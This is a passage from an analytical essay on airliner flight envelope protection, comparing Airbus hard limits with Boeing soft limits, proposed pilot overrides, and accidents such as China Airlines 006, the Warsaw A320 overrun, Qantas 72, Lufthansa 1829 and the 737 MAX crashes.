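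The raw figures are close. With the aggressive pull, the A330 lost less height than the 777 in both configurations, while the 777 spent 0.3 to 0.5 seconds less below its entry height. Differences in speed, weight and thrust could explain these small gaps.

The case for consistency rests mostly on the pilots' comments. In the 777 simulator, hard pulls overshot to between 25 and 30 degrees nose-up and set off several oscillations. In the real 777, the overshoot was often 2 or 3 degrees. With full back stick in the A330, the pilots had no target attitude to hold and reported a lower workload. They also found a steady pitch rate of 3 degrees a second hard to fly in either aircraft, since no cockpit instrument displays it. Rogers gives no measure of how much repeated runs varied, so "more consistent" is an expert impression, though a plausible one, because holding a stick against its stop takes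 less skill than holding an attitude.

The comparison between pulls in the A330 is stronger evidence than the comparison between manufacturers, because the aircraft and entry speed were nearly constant. The faster pull did better both times, and United Airlines changed its escape procedure as a result.

### The g limit that never came into play

None of the recorded escape runs reached 2.5 g. The A330 reached 1.44 g in landing configuration, where its limit is 2.0 g, and 1.83 g in clean configuration. The 777 peaked at 2.25 g. The test therefore provides no direct evidence about whether the 777 can exceed 2.5 g.

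At low speed the wing stalls before it can produce that much lift. The greatest load factor available depends on airspeed V and on the stalling speed in level flight, V_s:

n_max = (V / V_s)²

An aircraft flying 25 per cent above its stalling speed can pull only about 1.56 g, whatever its software allows. The A330's nose reached 31 degrees in the clean full-stick run, so the 30-degree pitch limit was probably acting as well.

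The gentle descent mattered too. If a pilot holds a constant load factor n, the height he loses while stopping a descent at vertical speed w is roughly:

h = w² / (2g(n − 1))

At a descent rate of 1,500 feet per minute, the formula gives an altitude loss of about 6.5 feet at 2.5 g and 5 feet at 3 g. The real losses were larger because the pilots took time to build up the pull and the aircraft mostly reached less than 2 g. At 15,000 feet per minute, the formula gives about 650 feet at 2.5 g and 485 feet at 3 g. The extra half g therefore makes almost no difference in the emergency the team flew, but it could save an aircraft recovering from a fast dive.

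### Whether the team's preference was reasonable

The team still preferred soft limits after these results. Rogers calls this "a subjective judgement", based on the premise that a pilot might need the aircraft's full aerodynamic capability in a situation the designers had not foreseen. According to the article in Lemurian, other handling tests also influenced the choice.

The premise is sound because a planned test covers only emergencies that somebody has already thought of, so good results with hard limits in a terrain escape can't show that pilots will never need to exceed those limits. Rogers cites a monitor on the A300 that Airbus engineers designed to reset the cockpit displays if its roll reading changed faster than 40 degrees a second. They assumed that no A300 would ever exceed that rate, but one did during an upset, and the crew temporarily lost all their displays. Rogers also reports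 a Boeing 727 simulator run in which the pilot pulled about 3.5 to 4 g to recover from a severe upset and still lost more than 5,000 feet.

But how much to give up to prepare for a surprise depends partly on how often each kind of limit would help. Hard limits help whenever a pilot escaping terrain pulls too timidly or too far. Exceeding 2.5 g helps only if the aircraft is fast enough to produce the extra lift, the structure holds, and the pilot uses the freedom well. The team did not estimate how often either case occurs. Its members were unusually skilled, two with test-pilot backgrounds, and they belonged to a union committed to the pilot's final authority.

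The team's premise supports an override better than it supports soft limits. A pilot can be able to override a limit without having to fly every ordinary escape by feel. Preferring the 777 was reasonable if those two aircraft were the only choices, but the team's own results supported a third design.

### Rogers and Lauber on an override button

Rogers proposed adding a button to the Airbus sidestick. As Aviation Today reported, one press would raise the limit from 2.5 to 3 g and a second would raise it to 3.5 g. Both settings stay within the structure's safety margin.

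Lauber conceded that Airbus's designers had probably not foreseen every circumstance, but replied that most fatal accidents involve either flight into terrain or loss of control, which Airbus had designed its limits to prevent. Rogers pointed out that the Airbus software contains a control law for abnormal attitudes, so its designers must have expected the aircraft to leave the normal envelope occasionally. Severe turbulence in another aircraft's wake might cause this.

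Lauber objected that another half g could turn an incipient stall into a full one. He would be right if the button released both the g limit and the separate angle-of-attack limit, and the run in which the 777 stopped climbing shows how dangerous a hard pull near the stall can be. If the button raised only the g limit, the angle-of-attack limit would still prevent the stall, and at low speed the button would do nothing.

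He also objected that airlines would have to train pilots to use the button, with "no supporting data on which to base procedures or training". This argument is stronger because a pilot facing a hillside has no time to work out whether his speed makes a second press useful. But the data was missing because the button did not exist, and the manufacturers' engineering simulators could have supplied some. The objection also counts against the 777's soft limit.

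The two men also argued about brakes. Lauber observed that anti-skid systems take control from the pilot and stop the aircraft better than the pilot could. Rogers answered that pilots still work the brakes with their feet and can switch the anti-skid off. He thus accepted that automatic control may perform better, and insisted only on a way to disengage it.

### The compromises the team proposed

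The team's main proposal was a hard-limited aircraft with an "instinctive cut-out" switch. A pilot would pull fully back to get the most the software allowed and, if that wasn't enough, could press the switch to use everything the wing could produce. The undated opening of Aviation Week's *Finding Common Ground* likewise suggests that combining features of the two makers' designs might be best.

Under this arrangement, the pilot pulls the stick to get the most the designers consider safe and presses the switch to go beyond that, whereas a 777 pilot does both with the same movement. The separate switch makes a pilot less likely to pass the limit through fright or a clumsy pull. However, as Rogers describes it, the switch turns off all the protections at once, including the one against stalling. His landing-configuration results suggest that a pilot close to the ground at low speed would do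 better to keep stall protection. The half-g button is therefore the safer of his two ideas, provided it leaves the angle-of-attack limit in place.

To reach the same compromise on the 777, the team proposed that the computers treat an abrupt pull as a demand for maximum performance and deliver the fastest rotation that the angle-of-attack and g limits allowed. The pilot could still pull past those limits to reach the wing's full capability. The team also wanted the speed brakes to retract automatically, as they do on the Airbus.

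Later research offers another way to combine the designs. In *Design of a Haptic Feedback System for Flight Envelope Protection*, Van Baelen, Ellerbroek and colleagues start from the passive, spring-loaded controls of several modern aircraft and develop feedback that a pilot can feel through the control.

The last proposal was to vary the g limit with weight, speed and balance. Engineers usually set the 2.5 g figure for an aircraft at its maximum take-off weight, and a lighter aircraft needs less lift to pull the same g. Rogers worked through an A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds. At 2.5 g its wings produce 424,375 pounds of lift. After it has burned fuel and weighs 130,000 pounds, the same lift gives:

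n = 424,375 / 130,000 ≈ 3.3 g

By this calculation, the pilot could have another 0.8 g without using any of the structure's 50 per cent safety margin. Rogers included the margin and got 4.9 g, but he acknowledged that no engineering analysis supported so high a figure, citing a conversation with an Airbus engineering executive. Total lift is also only one of the loads that matter. An engine weighs the same however much fuel the aircraft has burned, so each extra g still increases the force on its mounting. Airbus would have had to check such parts before raising the limit, but the pilot would have gained the extra performance without having to decide, in the last seconds before impact, whether to press a button.

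## Emergencies in which pilots needed more than the limit allowed

The argument for letting pilots exceed the limit also draws on real emergencies. It is easy to show that a crew exceeded, or wanted to exceed, what a hard limit would have allowed, but harder to show that they needed to, and the accident records do not always support that claim.

### China Airlines 006

On 19 February 1985 a Boeing 747SP with 274 people aboard was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles north-west of San Francisco, when its outer right engine lost power. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder, almost second by second.

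Having lost thrust on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll that way. A pilot would correct this mainly with the rudder. The autopilot could use only the ailerons and spoilers on the wings, and could turn the control wheel no further than about 23 degrees. It reached that limit a minute after the engine flamed out, and the aircraft began to roll slowly to the right. The captain was watching his airspeed, which kept falling. By the time he disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster, the bank had reached 64 degrees.

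The aircraft rolled through almost a full turn, with its nose as much as 69 degrees below the horizon. It entered cloud, where the pilots stopped trusting their attitude instruments and lost track of their orientation. The flight recorder registered 4.8 g at about 30,500 feet and 5.1 g at about 19,100 feet. The captain began to regain control only when the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. He steadied it at 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after disconnecting the autopilot.

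Air loads tore off large parts of the tailplane, including most of the outer elevators, and bent the wingtips up 2 to 3 inches. Aviation Today repeated a report that the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail, had fallen into the Pacific, but NTSB investigators found it lying loose in the tail cone. The crew landed at San Francisco with two people seriously injured.

### What each side's counterfactual rests on

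Rogers cites this flight to support his statement that crews have "needed or used" more than 2.5 g to recover from an upset. The recorder proves that this crew used more than 2.5 g, but the evidence that they needed it is much weaker.

After the 4.8 g pull, the aircraft fell another 20,000 feet. The 5.1 g pull did slow the descent, but the crew still had 19,000 feet below them. Between 30,000 and 14,500 feet, the descent averaged about 18,000 feet per minute. By the approximation used earlier for the terrain escape, stopping that descent takes roughly 970 feet at 2.5 g and 350 feet at 5.1 g. Even at twice that rate, a steady 2.5 g would have stopped the descent in less than 4,000 feet.

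The final recovery used far less than 2.5 g. The captain said the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 180 knots, and its stalling speed was about 155. The greatest load the wing could produce was therefore:

n_max = (180 / 155)² ≈ 1.35 g

Seeing the horizon helped the captain more than the extra g did. But this arithmetic assumes level wings and a steady pull, and a disoriented pilot doesn't keep the wings level or pull steadily. With only 2.5 g available, the aircraft would also have stayed longer in its first dive and gained more speed. The recorder lost too much data to show how much more.

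Airbus's John Lauber replied in Aviation Today that the company's protections would have prevented the upset from developing. On a four-engined A340, he said, the low-speed protection would have disconnected the altitude hold and traded height for speed. This assumes that the protection would have engaged in time, but the 747 was still flying at 221 knots, well above its stalling speed, when the captain disconnected the autopilot. However, the margin at 41,000 feet is thinner than the difference between those two speeds suggests.

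The case for Airbus's bank protection is stronger. In normal law, an Airbus at 64 degrees of bank rolls back to 33 unless the pilot holds the stick to the side. The 747 still had unused roll control at 64 degrees, because the flight recorder later shows the wheel turned 57 degrees to the left, more than twice what the autopilot could command. A computer that could use that extra control could probably have stopped the roll.

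A pilot flying by hand could also have prevented the loss of control. Under Boeing's training manual, crews were supposed to trim the rudder and disconnect the autopilot after an engine failure, and the captain had more than three minutes to do this. The NTSB blamed his preoccupation with the engine and his reliance on the autopilot. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights, and both had continued safely.

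### The lockout at Warsaw

In the Warsaw overrun of 14 September 1993, the pilots plainly needed the speed brakes and reverse thrust they were trying to use. The A320 had switches that sensed when the wheels were on the ground, and its designers had removed the pilots' ability to overrule them. Older airliners had such switches too, but Rogers writes that their pilots could still deploy the speed brakes by hand and select reverse thrust.

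Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, in its *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), set out the conditions that the A320's logic imposed:

- The ground spoilers, panels that rise from the wing and destroy its lift, extended only if the shock absorbers on both main legs were compressed or the wheels on both were turning faster than 72 knots. Compressing one leg took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms.
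- Reverse thrust needed both shock absorbers compressed, whatever the wheel speed.
- The wheel brakes had a separate test, which depended on how fast the wheels were turning.

The Lufthansa crew had added about 20 knots to their approach speed because other pilots had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind. Clive Leyman, an engineer who had earlier worked with Airbus, modelled the landing in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996). He estimated that when the nosewheel touched at 149 knots, the wings were still carrying 49.5 of the aircraft's roughly 59 tonnes, leaving 9.3 tonnes on the wheels. Compressing both main legs took 12.6 tonnes. Water on the runway kept the tyres from spinning up, so the wheel-speed condition failed too. The spoilers would have put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, but the logic prevented them from deploying until enough weight was already there.

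The A320's right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway in Warsaw. Within four seconds, the crew had selected full reverse thrust. The aircraft's logic did not release the spoilers and reversers until the left main wheels registered contact, nine seconds after the right, at 1,525 metres. The wheel brakes became effective 13 seconds after touchdown, according to the University of Bielefeld's *The A320 Accident in Warsaw*. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. One pilot and one passenger died.

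The Main Commission found that a crew could not override the lockout in an emergency. It recommended that Airbus study whether pilots could then use the spoilers and reversers "independently of meeting the criteria imposed by aircraft logics", and consider allowing more reverse thrust. But it attributed the accident to the crew's decisions, with the aircraft's design as a contributing factor. The crew had landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, and could still have abandoned the landing.

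Leyman calculated how much the lockout mattered. He put the distance to a complete stop, measured from the start of the runway, at 3,160 metres. He writes that immediate braking would have cut this to 2,510 metres, but in his table that figure also assumes no aquaplaning, in which the tyres ride on a film of water. Removing only the braking delay gives 2,745 metres, 55 metres short of the runway's end. A slower approach, at the top of the speed and tailwind ranges in Lufthansa's manual, would have helped more. At that speed, with the wings level, both legs would have compressed at once, and he calculates that the aircraft would have stopped in 2,225 metres.

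An emergency override would have saved less time than better logic. The crew selected reverse thrust five seconds before the logic released it, so an override could have saved at most five of the nine seconds, minus the time they needed to notice the delay and reach for the override. Leyman's faster stop assumes that one main wheel and the nosewheel are enough to start the sequence, as on the A330 and A340.

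Airbus improved the logic but gave pilots no override. Rogers reports that the speed brakes now extend slightly when the sensors detect weight on only one main leg, which presses the aircraft onto the runway so that the full sequence can begin. Leyman had heard informally of a similar change, which removed part of the lift at touchdown but left enough for the crew to climb away again. Airbus's change deals with the failure at Warsaw without letting a pilot select reverse thrust in the air. If something else kept the sensors from detecting a landing, the crew would still have to wait for the full sequence to begin.

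### A hijacking and a ditching

On 7 April 1994 an off-duty FedEx flight engineer, Auburn Calloway, attacked the three crew members of FedEx flight 705, a DC-10 cargo aircraft, with hammers soon after it left Memphis. The first officer, Jim Tucker, had a fractured skull but manoeuvred the aircraft violently to keep Calloway off his feet while the other two fought him. The best-known accounts, written by journalists, describe a roll that took the DC-10 nearly upside down and a dive beyond its maximum speed. The crew overpowered Calloway and landed back at Memphis.

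This case supports Rogers's premise about unforeseen emergencies better than any other here. Airbus justifies the pitch limits in its manual by saying that no emergency calls for a steeper attitude. It was presumably thinking of pilots who want to fly efficiently, whereas Tucker wanted to make it impossible to stand in the cabin.

In an Airbus, the injured pilot could not have rolled past 67 degrees. He could still have varied the load between 2.5 g and -1 g, enough to press a man to the floor at two and a half times his weight and then throw him against the ceiling. He could have done this without fear of breaking the aircraft, which would have helped because he was badly hurt and flying while others fought behind him. It is unclear whether this would have been enough, because the accounts do not establish which movements unbalanced Calloway.

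On 15 January 2009 US Airways flight 1549, an A320, hit a flock of birds about two minutes after take-off from New York. It lost almost all thrust, and Captain Chesley Sullenberger ditched it on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board got out, five of them with serious injuries, according to the NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds*.

Just before touching the water, a pilot flares, raising the nose to slow the descent. *Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the FAA, the American aviation regulator, states that when Sullenberger pulled back, the angle-of-attack protection "inhibited the flare". The aircraft's angle of attack rose from about 8 to about 13 degrees in the final descent, and it hit the water at about 125 knots.

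In this mode full back stick should command the maximum angle of attack, and pilots learn to expect that. The NTSB notes, however, that under certain conditions other features of the software can weaken the pilot's input, so the aircraft never reaches that maximum. According to a post in the pilots' forum thread *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, the cause was a function that damps slow exchanges of height and speed, and the nose was 9.5 degrees above the horizon at touchdown, against a recommended 10 to 12. The post is weak evidence for the exact figures, but it suggests that the shortfall was a degree or two.

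The NTSB concluded that pilots would understand the aircraft better if their training told them that the computers may weaken their stick inputs in this mode. In a recommendation quoted in the forum thread, it asked the FAA to require Airbus operators to teach this. That was reasonable, because although a slightly higher nose would have softened the impact, a pilot without engines who pulls too far a few feet above the water stalls the aircraft, which then drops the rest of the way.

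The NTSB found that Sullenberger also did not get the spoken low-energy warning. Terrain warnings take priority over it, and they sounded repeatedly during the descent. A pilot relying on warnings alone would have been worse off at that moment than one with a working hard limit.

### Cali

On 20 December 1995 the crew of American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757, strayed off course at night while descending towards Cali in Colombia. A terrain warning sounded and they pulled up, but they left the speed brakes extended. The aircraft hit a mountain, killing 159 people.

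The 757 has conventional controls and no Airbus-style envelope protection. To get the most climb from it, a pilot must hold the nose at the angle where the stick shaker just begins to activate. Rogers describes this as quite difficult because the column forces change as speed and thrust change. He quotes the Colombian investigators' estimate that if the crew had held that angle perfectly, the aircraft could have been climbing 300 feet above the point of impact. He concludes that a fly-by-wire design might have made a difference.

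The estimate measures height above the point of impact, not above the ridge. An Airbus also would not have gained all of that height, because its computers hold the wing slightly below its angle of greatest lift. But an Airbus pilot gets close to the best climb by pulling the stick to its stop, and the speed brakes retract automatically.

The Cali crew would have had part of the same help in a 777, which marks the pitch limit on its display, although in 1999 its speed brakes did not retract automatically. Much of what the crew lacked was help in flying the manoeuvre accurately, which designers can provide whether or not they let the pilot pull past the limit.

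### The MD-90 throttle gate

The MD-90's throttle bar separates ordinary use from an override. According to Rogers, airlines bought the aircraft's engines rated at 25,000 or 28,000 pounds of thrust, but each could produce more than 30,000. A pilot gets the rated thrust by pushing the throttles forward to the bar, and the rest by pushing them through it. McDonnell Douglas's designers felt they could not justify an aircraft hitting the ground with thousands of pounds of thrust unused.

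The extra climb rate depends on the speed V, the extra thrust ΔT and the aircraft's weight W:

Δ(climb rate) = V × ΔT / W

Rogers calculates that another 3,000 pounds of thrust adds 306 feet per minute to the climb rate of an Airbus A319 weighing 150,000 pounds and flying at 151 knots, or about 100 feet in 20 seconds. In simulated windshear after take-off, United Airlines pilots lost an average of 395 feet in an A320 with the more powerful of two engine types and 495 feet with the other, which had about 10 per cent less thrust. The more powerful engines therefore reduced the height lost by a fifth, though Rogers's paper calls this a doubling of the safety margin.

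The gate suits a frightened pilot because he can override the limit by pushing the throttles further the way he is already pushing them, without a second person or a separate switch. He can feel from the bar that he is leaving the normal range. The engines keep their overspeed protection, which is more important than the limit he overrides. The designers later did the same for reverse thrust. They had first reduced it at low airspeed, partly to protect the engines from debris damage, but at the pilots' union's suggestion they let a pilot pull the lever through a second stop for full emergency reverse.

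Other manufacturers and airlines made thrust a hard limit. At least one A319 operator capped its engines at 22,000 pounds of thrust each, although the aircraft was certified for 23,500. Pilots of the 777 could override its flight control limits by pulling hard enough, but a setting in the engine's computer fixed the maximum thrust, and the crew could not exceed it even in an emergency. Rogers accepts that some caps are necessary, because more thrust on one side makes an aircraft harder to control after an engine failure. He objects to caps that exist to save fuel and reduce engine wear, because they put an airline's costs ahead of the last few hundred feet a crew might need in an emergency.

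### How rare these emergencies are

The table gives a judgement of how a hard limit affected each flight, or would have.

| Flight | Limit | Likely effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 006 | Airbus-style protections, which the 747 lacked | The bank limit would probably have prevented the upset; a 2.5 g limit alone would probably still have allowed a recovery |
| Lufthansa at Warsaw | Landing lockout, which the A320 had | Without the delay the aircraft would probably have stopped just inside the runway |
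| FedEx 705 | Bank, pitch and load limits, which the DC-10 lacked | Uncertain; violent manoeuvres would still have been possible |
| US Airways 1549 | Angle-of-attack limit, which the A320 had | Probably a somewhat harder touchdown, with less risk of a stall |
| American 965 | Angle-of-attack limit and automatic speed-brake retraction, which the 757 lacked | Possibly enough extra height to clear the mountain |

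Warsaw is the only one of the five cases in which a working limit probably turned a survivable situation into an accident, and that limit did not restrict g.

Flights that need more than 2.5 g must be extremely rare. Rogers had every reason to collect examples, and the only airline flight he names is China Airlines 006. Airliners made well over ten million flights a year between that accident and his paper in 1999, so the one known case represents a rate below one in 100 million flights. Some cases surely went unrecorded, since a crew without a g meter may overstress an aircraft without knowing it. Even if the true number were ten times higher, the rate would be below one in ten million.

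By Rogers's own account, flight into terrain was the leading cause of fatal accidents, and the Airbus limits help an ordinary pilot in that situation. This is a strong reason to keep the protections but a much weaker reason not to add an override, because an override does little harm if nobody uses it. The risk is that pilots will use it when they should not, and Rogers gives no figures for how often MD-90 crews pushed through the gate, rightly or wrongly.

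## Protections that acted on false sensor readings

At Warsaw the sensors measured the load on the wheels correctly, but the rule Airbus had based on those measurements was flawed. In the cases below, the rules were mostly sound but the sensor readings were false, so the software acted against a danger that did not exist. The crew had to work out why while the aircraft was descending.

### Qantas 72

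On 7 October 2008, a Qantas A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people aboard. Three separate units supplied its flight computers with airspeed, altitude, attitude and angle of attack. At 12:40:26 local time, unit 1 began sending brief false values, or spikes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traces many of these spikes to a processor that attached the label of one quantity to the value of another.

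Two seconds later the autopilot disconnected and the captain took over. Stall and overspeed warnings both sounded. Within two minutes the captain had recognised that his fluctuating airspeed and altitude readings were unreliable, and he flew by the standby instruments and the other pilot's display. But no message indicated a problem with the flight controls. Unit 1 had flagged its attitude data as invalid while still sending its angle of attack as valid.

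At 12:42:27 the computers pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back immediately, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It had dropped about 150 feet by the time it responded normally, and it lost 690 feet in all before he recovered. The pitch-down threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling. A second, milder pitch-down followed at 12:45:08, and again the stick had no effect for at least two seconds. The ATSB counted at least 119 people injured, 12 of them seriously.

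The computers had a filter against false readings. They compared the three angle-of-attack values and normally used the average of the first two. If either deviated sharply from the others, they used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This blocked a single spike, but two spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get through. Peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations in the early 1990s had not revealed this flaw.

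An override would have done little to protect the passengers. The false command lasted less than two seconds, hardly longer than a pilot needs to notice it and react. The crew had a better opportunity in the two minutes before, when shutting down unit 1 would have stopped the spikes. But the on-screen procedure for the attitude fault called only for changing the captain's source of attitude and heading data. The crew did this after the first pitch-down, and it did not prevent the second.

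According to the ATSB, Airbus issued a new crew procedure eight days after the accident and later redesigned the filter so that bad data from any one unit could not affect it. The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340.

### Lufthansa 1829

On 5 November 2014, a Lufthansa A321 flying from Bilbao to Munich had two bad sources that agreed with each other, unlike Qantas 72, which had one bad source and two good ones. Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, gives these local times in its *Interim Report* (2015).

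| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:48 | The aircraft takes off in rain with 109 people aboard |
| 07:56–07:57 | Angle-of-attack sensors 1 and 2 freeze in position during the climb |
| 08:03:52 | The crew disengage the autopilot near 31,000 feet; the protection engages and lowers the nose |
| About 45 seconds later | The co-pilot reports that the aircraft is barely responding; the commander takes over and pulls the stick fully back |
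| 08:04:54 | The computers reject the third sensor, the only one still working |
| 08:05:20 | The aircraft is level at 27,000 feet, with the stick held two-thirds back |
| 08:36 | The crew switch off air-data unit 3 without effect, then switch it on again |
| 08:59 | The crew switch off air-data unit 2; the aircraft enters alternate law and the protection stops |
| 09:49 | The aircraft lands safely |

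The frozen reading of about 4.5 degrees was harmless at first. Alpha prot, the angle at which the protection engages, falls as the Mach number rises. By the time the aircraft reached Mach 0.675, alpha prot had fallen to 4.2 degrees, below the frozen reading, so the computers treated a normal climb as an approach to the stall.

If the angle that the stick commands rises evenly from alpha prot to alpha max, a simplified version of the rule is:

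α_demand = α_prot + s × (α_max − α_prot)

Here s is 0 with the stick centred and 1 with it fully back. While the sensors are stuck at 4.5 degrees, the computers keep lowering the nose until the pilot demands at least 4.5 degrees. With alpha max at 5.8 degrees, the pilot needs s = 0.3 / 1.6, or about a fifth of the stick's travel. As the aircraft descends, it gains speed, both thresholds fall, and the pilot has to pull further. At Mach 0.79 this crew needed two-thirds of the travel. If alpha max fell below 4.5 degrees, s would have to exceed 1, and no stick position would stop the dive. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) quotes a directive in which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) warned of that worst case.

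The comparison between sensors made matters worse. It follows the majority, which works well when sensors fail one at a time for unrelated reasons. Here the same cold climb had frozen two of them at nearly the same angle, so the healthy sensor was in the minority. A military AI's cross-check would fail in the same way if several intelligence reports all came from one mistaken informant.

The pilots worked out fairly soon that their airspeed reading was right by checking it against the handbook's pitch and power figures, but they could not find a procedure that fitted the problem. They exchanged text messages with Lufthansa's technicians, who had received the sensor values automatically and first suggested switching off unit 3, which was working correctly. The pilots had to hold the stick back for nearly 54 minutes before they worked out which unit to switch off. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route,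 near Pamplona Spain, 2014* says in its summary that the crew deactivated two units, but its detailed account agrees with the BFU that switching off unit 2 was enough, because the computers had already rejected unit 3.

### A switch-off procedure that crews misused

Blocked sensors had already set off the same protection on an Airbus A330 in November 2012. *Max ogsa Airbus har hatt sine problemer* (2019), a repost on Grams Luftfartsblogg, describes the emergency procedure that followed, which required crews to switch off air-data units. Investigators suspected the sensors' conical mounting plates, and operators went back to flat ones, but the Lufthansa A321 had flat plates.

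In December 2014 Airbus published a procedure for all A320, A330 and A340 crews to use if the nose keeps going down despite full back stick. They must leave one air-data unit on and switch off the other two. EASA made the procedure mandatory the next day. It turned the Lufthansa crew's workaround into an override, though a clumsy one, because it removed several other protections along with the faulty one.

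Airbus's *Overspeed event with crew take-over and OEB49 application*, published in July 2019, is the closest thing in this record to a count of how pilots use such an override. It reported six cases of crews using the procedure wrongly and none of crews using it correctly. Two of the six crews had seen a normal change on the speed display during a turn. Another was already in alternate law, where there was no such protection to switch off. The other three had encountered an overspeed and pulled up sharply.

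One of those three was flying an A340 at 38,000 feet when its tailwind dropped by 41 knots in 14 seconds and set off an overspeed warning. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled back hard. About 15 seconds later the crew switched off two air-data units, which removed the protections and disconnected the automatic thrust, leaving the engines at idle. The aircraft climbed for 32 seconds while its speed fell, until four stall warnings sounded. The crew recovered, switched the units back on and landed normally. According to Airbus's simulations, the aircraft would have stayed on its path if the crew had left the autopilot on.

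Airbus has an interest in keeping pilots from disabling its protections, and its count includes only what airlines reported. The count of zero is also weak evidence of whether crews would recognise a real fault, because Airbus knew of none after 2014. Simulators could not reproduce the fault properly, and Airbus says some airlines trained for it with a misleading substitute. Still, we should expect most uses of the override to be mistakes, even if crews rarely confuse turns and overspeeds with the fault, because these happen far more often than two sensors freezing at the same angle.

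### MCAS and the two 737 MAX accidents

Boeing is known for leaving the pilot in charge, but the 737 MAX suggests that giving pilots an override is not enough to make an automated system safe. The MAX had a new function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Creedy (2019), in *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, describes its purpose as making the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose pointed too high. To do this, MCAS trimmed the stabiliser nose-down. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

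Strictly speaking, MCAS was not a hard limit, because a pilot could stop it by pressing the trim switches on the control wheel or disable it with two cut-out switches on the centre pedestal.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta with a left angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the airspeed and altitude displays on the two sides disagreed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began moving the stabiliser nose-down for up to ten seconds at a time. The captain interrupted it by trimming the nose back up, but it could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He did this more than 20 times.

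About ten minutes into the 11-minute flight, the captain handed control to the first officer. According to Grams Luftfartsblogg's *What The Lion Air Report Tells Us About MAX, Crew And Maintenance* (2019), he did not mention how hard the aircraft was to control or that it needed repeated nose-up trim. The first officer trimmed too little, and the aircraft dived into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard.

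The crew's instinct was to pull back on the column, as a 777 crew's would be. On earlier 737s, pulling back also interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing had bypassed this feature for MCAS because MCAS had to work while the pilot was pulling. The pilot could hold the nose up against one activation, but uncorrected trim accumulated. AirInsight reproduces a finding that repeated activations could make the column too heavy to hold and that the elevators alone could not counter the accumulated trim. Boeing had assumed otherwise in its hazard assessment.

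To use the cut-out switches, the crew had to recognise the stabiliser problem amid several other alarms and then connect it to the runaway stabiliser checklist. MCAS stopped whenever the captain trimmed, unlike a classic runaway, which keeps going. The Lion Air crew never consulted that checklist. The previous night, a different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault. That crew, which had a third pilot observing in the cockpit, used the switches and reached Jakarta.

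By the time of the second accident, on 10 March 2019, Boeing had told airlines about MCAS and the cut-out switches. The left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 failed just after take-off, and SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four MCAS activations. This crew did use the switches about two minutes into the flight. But the stabiliser was already well nose-down and the aircraft was flying fast, so air loads made the manual trim wheel too stiff to turn. When the pilots restored electric trim, MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

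### Why the cut-out switches were not enough

Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat a false MCAS activation as an ordinary trim failure and deal with it in seconds. Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, told families that such assumptions, "even though consistent with current industry guidelines, turned out to be incorrect" (The Jakarta Post, *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash*, 2019). The committee also said that the lack of guidance on MCAS had made it harder for crews to respond.

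Boeing's designers classed the failure as manageable because they assumed ordinary crews would manage it, but two of the three crews who faced it did not. The KNKT also found fault with others in the Lion Air crash. The airline's mechanics had not fixed the problem after the previous flight, and examiners had noted the first officer's difficulty with manual flying. A stronger crew might have saved the aircraft. The Ethiopian crash is stronger evidence against the designers' assumption, because its crew knew about the switches and used them.

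The MAX had no equivalent of the MD-90's throttle gate. Pulling harder did not stop MCAS, so the pilots had to find a different control, and each uncorrected activation left them less time to do so. An override is therefore usable only if the operator can recognise the fault and reach the control in time. A commander who can overrule an AI only through an unfamiliar menu during an attack has much the same problem.

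Nobody died on Qantas 72 or Lufthansa 1829, where the software imposed hard limits. The two MAX accidents killed 346 people in an aircraft whose automatic trim the pilots could always switch off. These incidents are too few to establish whether hard or soft limits are safer, and a false pitch-down near the ground could have destroyed an Airbus too. They do show that letting pilots override an automatic function does not remove the need to limit how much damage it can do before they override it.

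### How the makers fixed the measurements

Boeing changed both how the MAX's MCAS software uses sensor readings and how much authority it has over the stabiliser. The software that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and disables MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS acts only once for each genuine high angle of attack, and it can't move the stabiliser further than a pilot can counter by pulling the column. The FAA also required revised checklists and simulator training that included an MCAS failure.

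A computer with two sensors can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is right, so the safe response is to switch the function off. That works for MCAS because pilots can still fly a MAX without it. Airbus needed its protection to keep working after a single failure, and the A321 had shown that two failed sensors could give matching readings. EASA's *AD 2015-0087* (2015) ordered the sensors replaced on the A320 family. The FAA followed with its own rule, summarised by the US Department of Transportation, requiring airlines to replace some sensors and test the heating of others.

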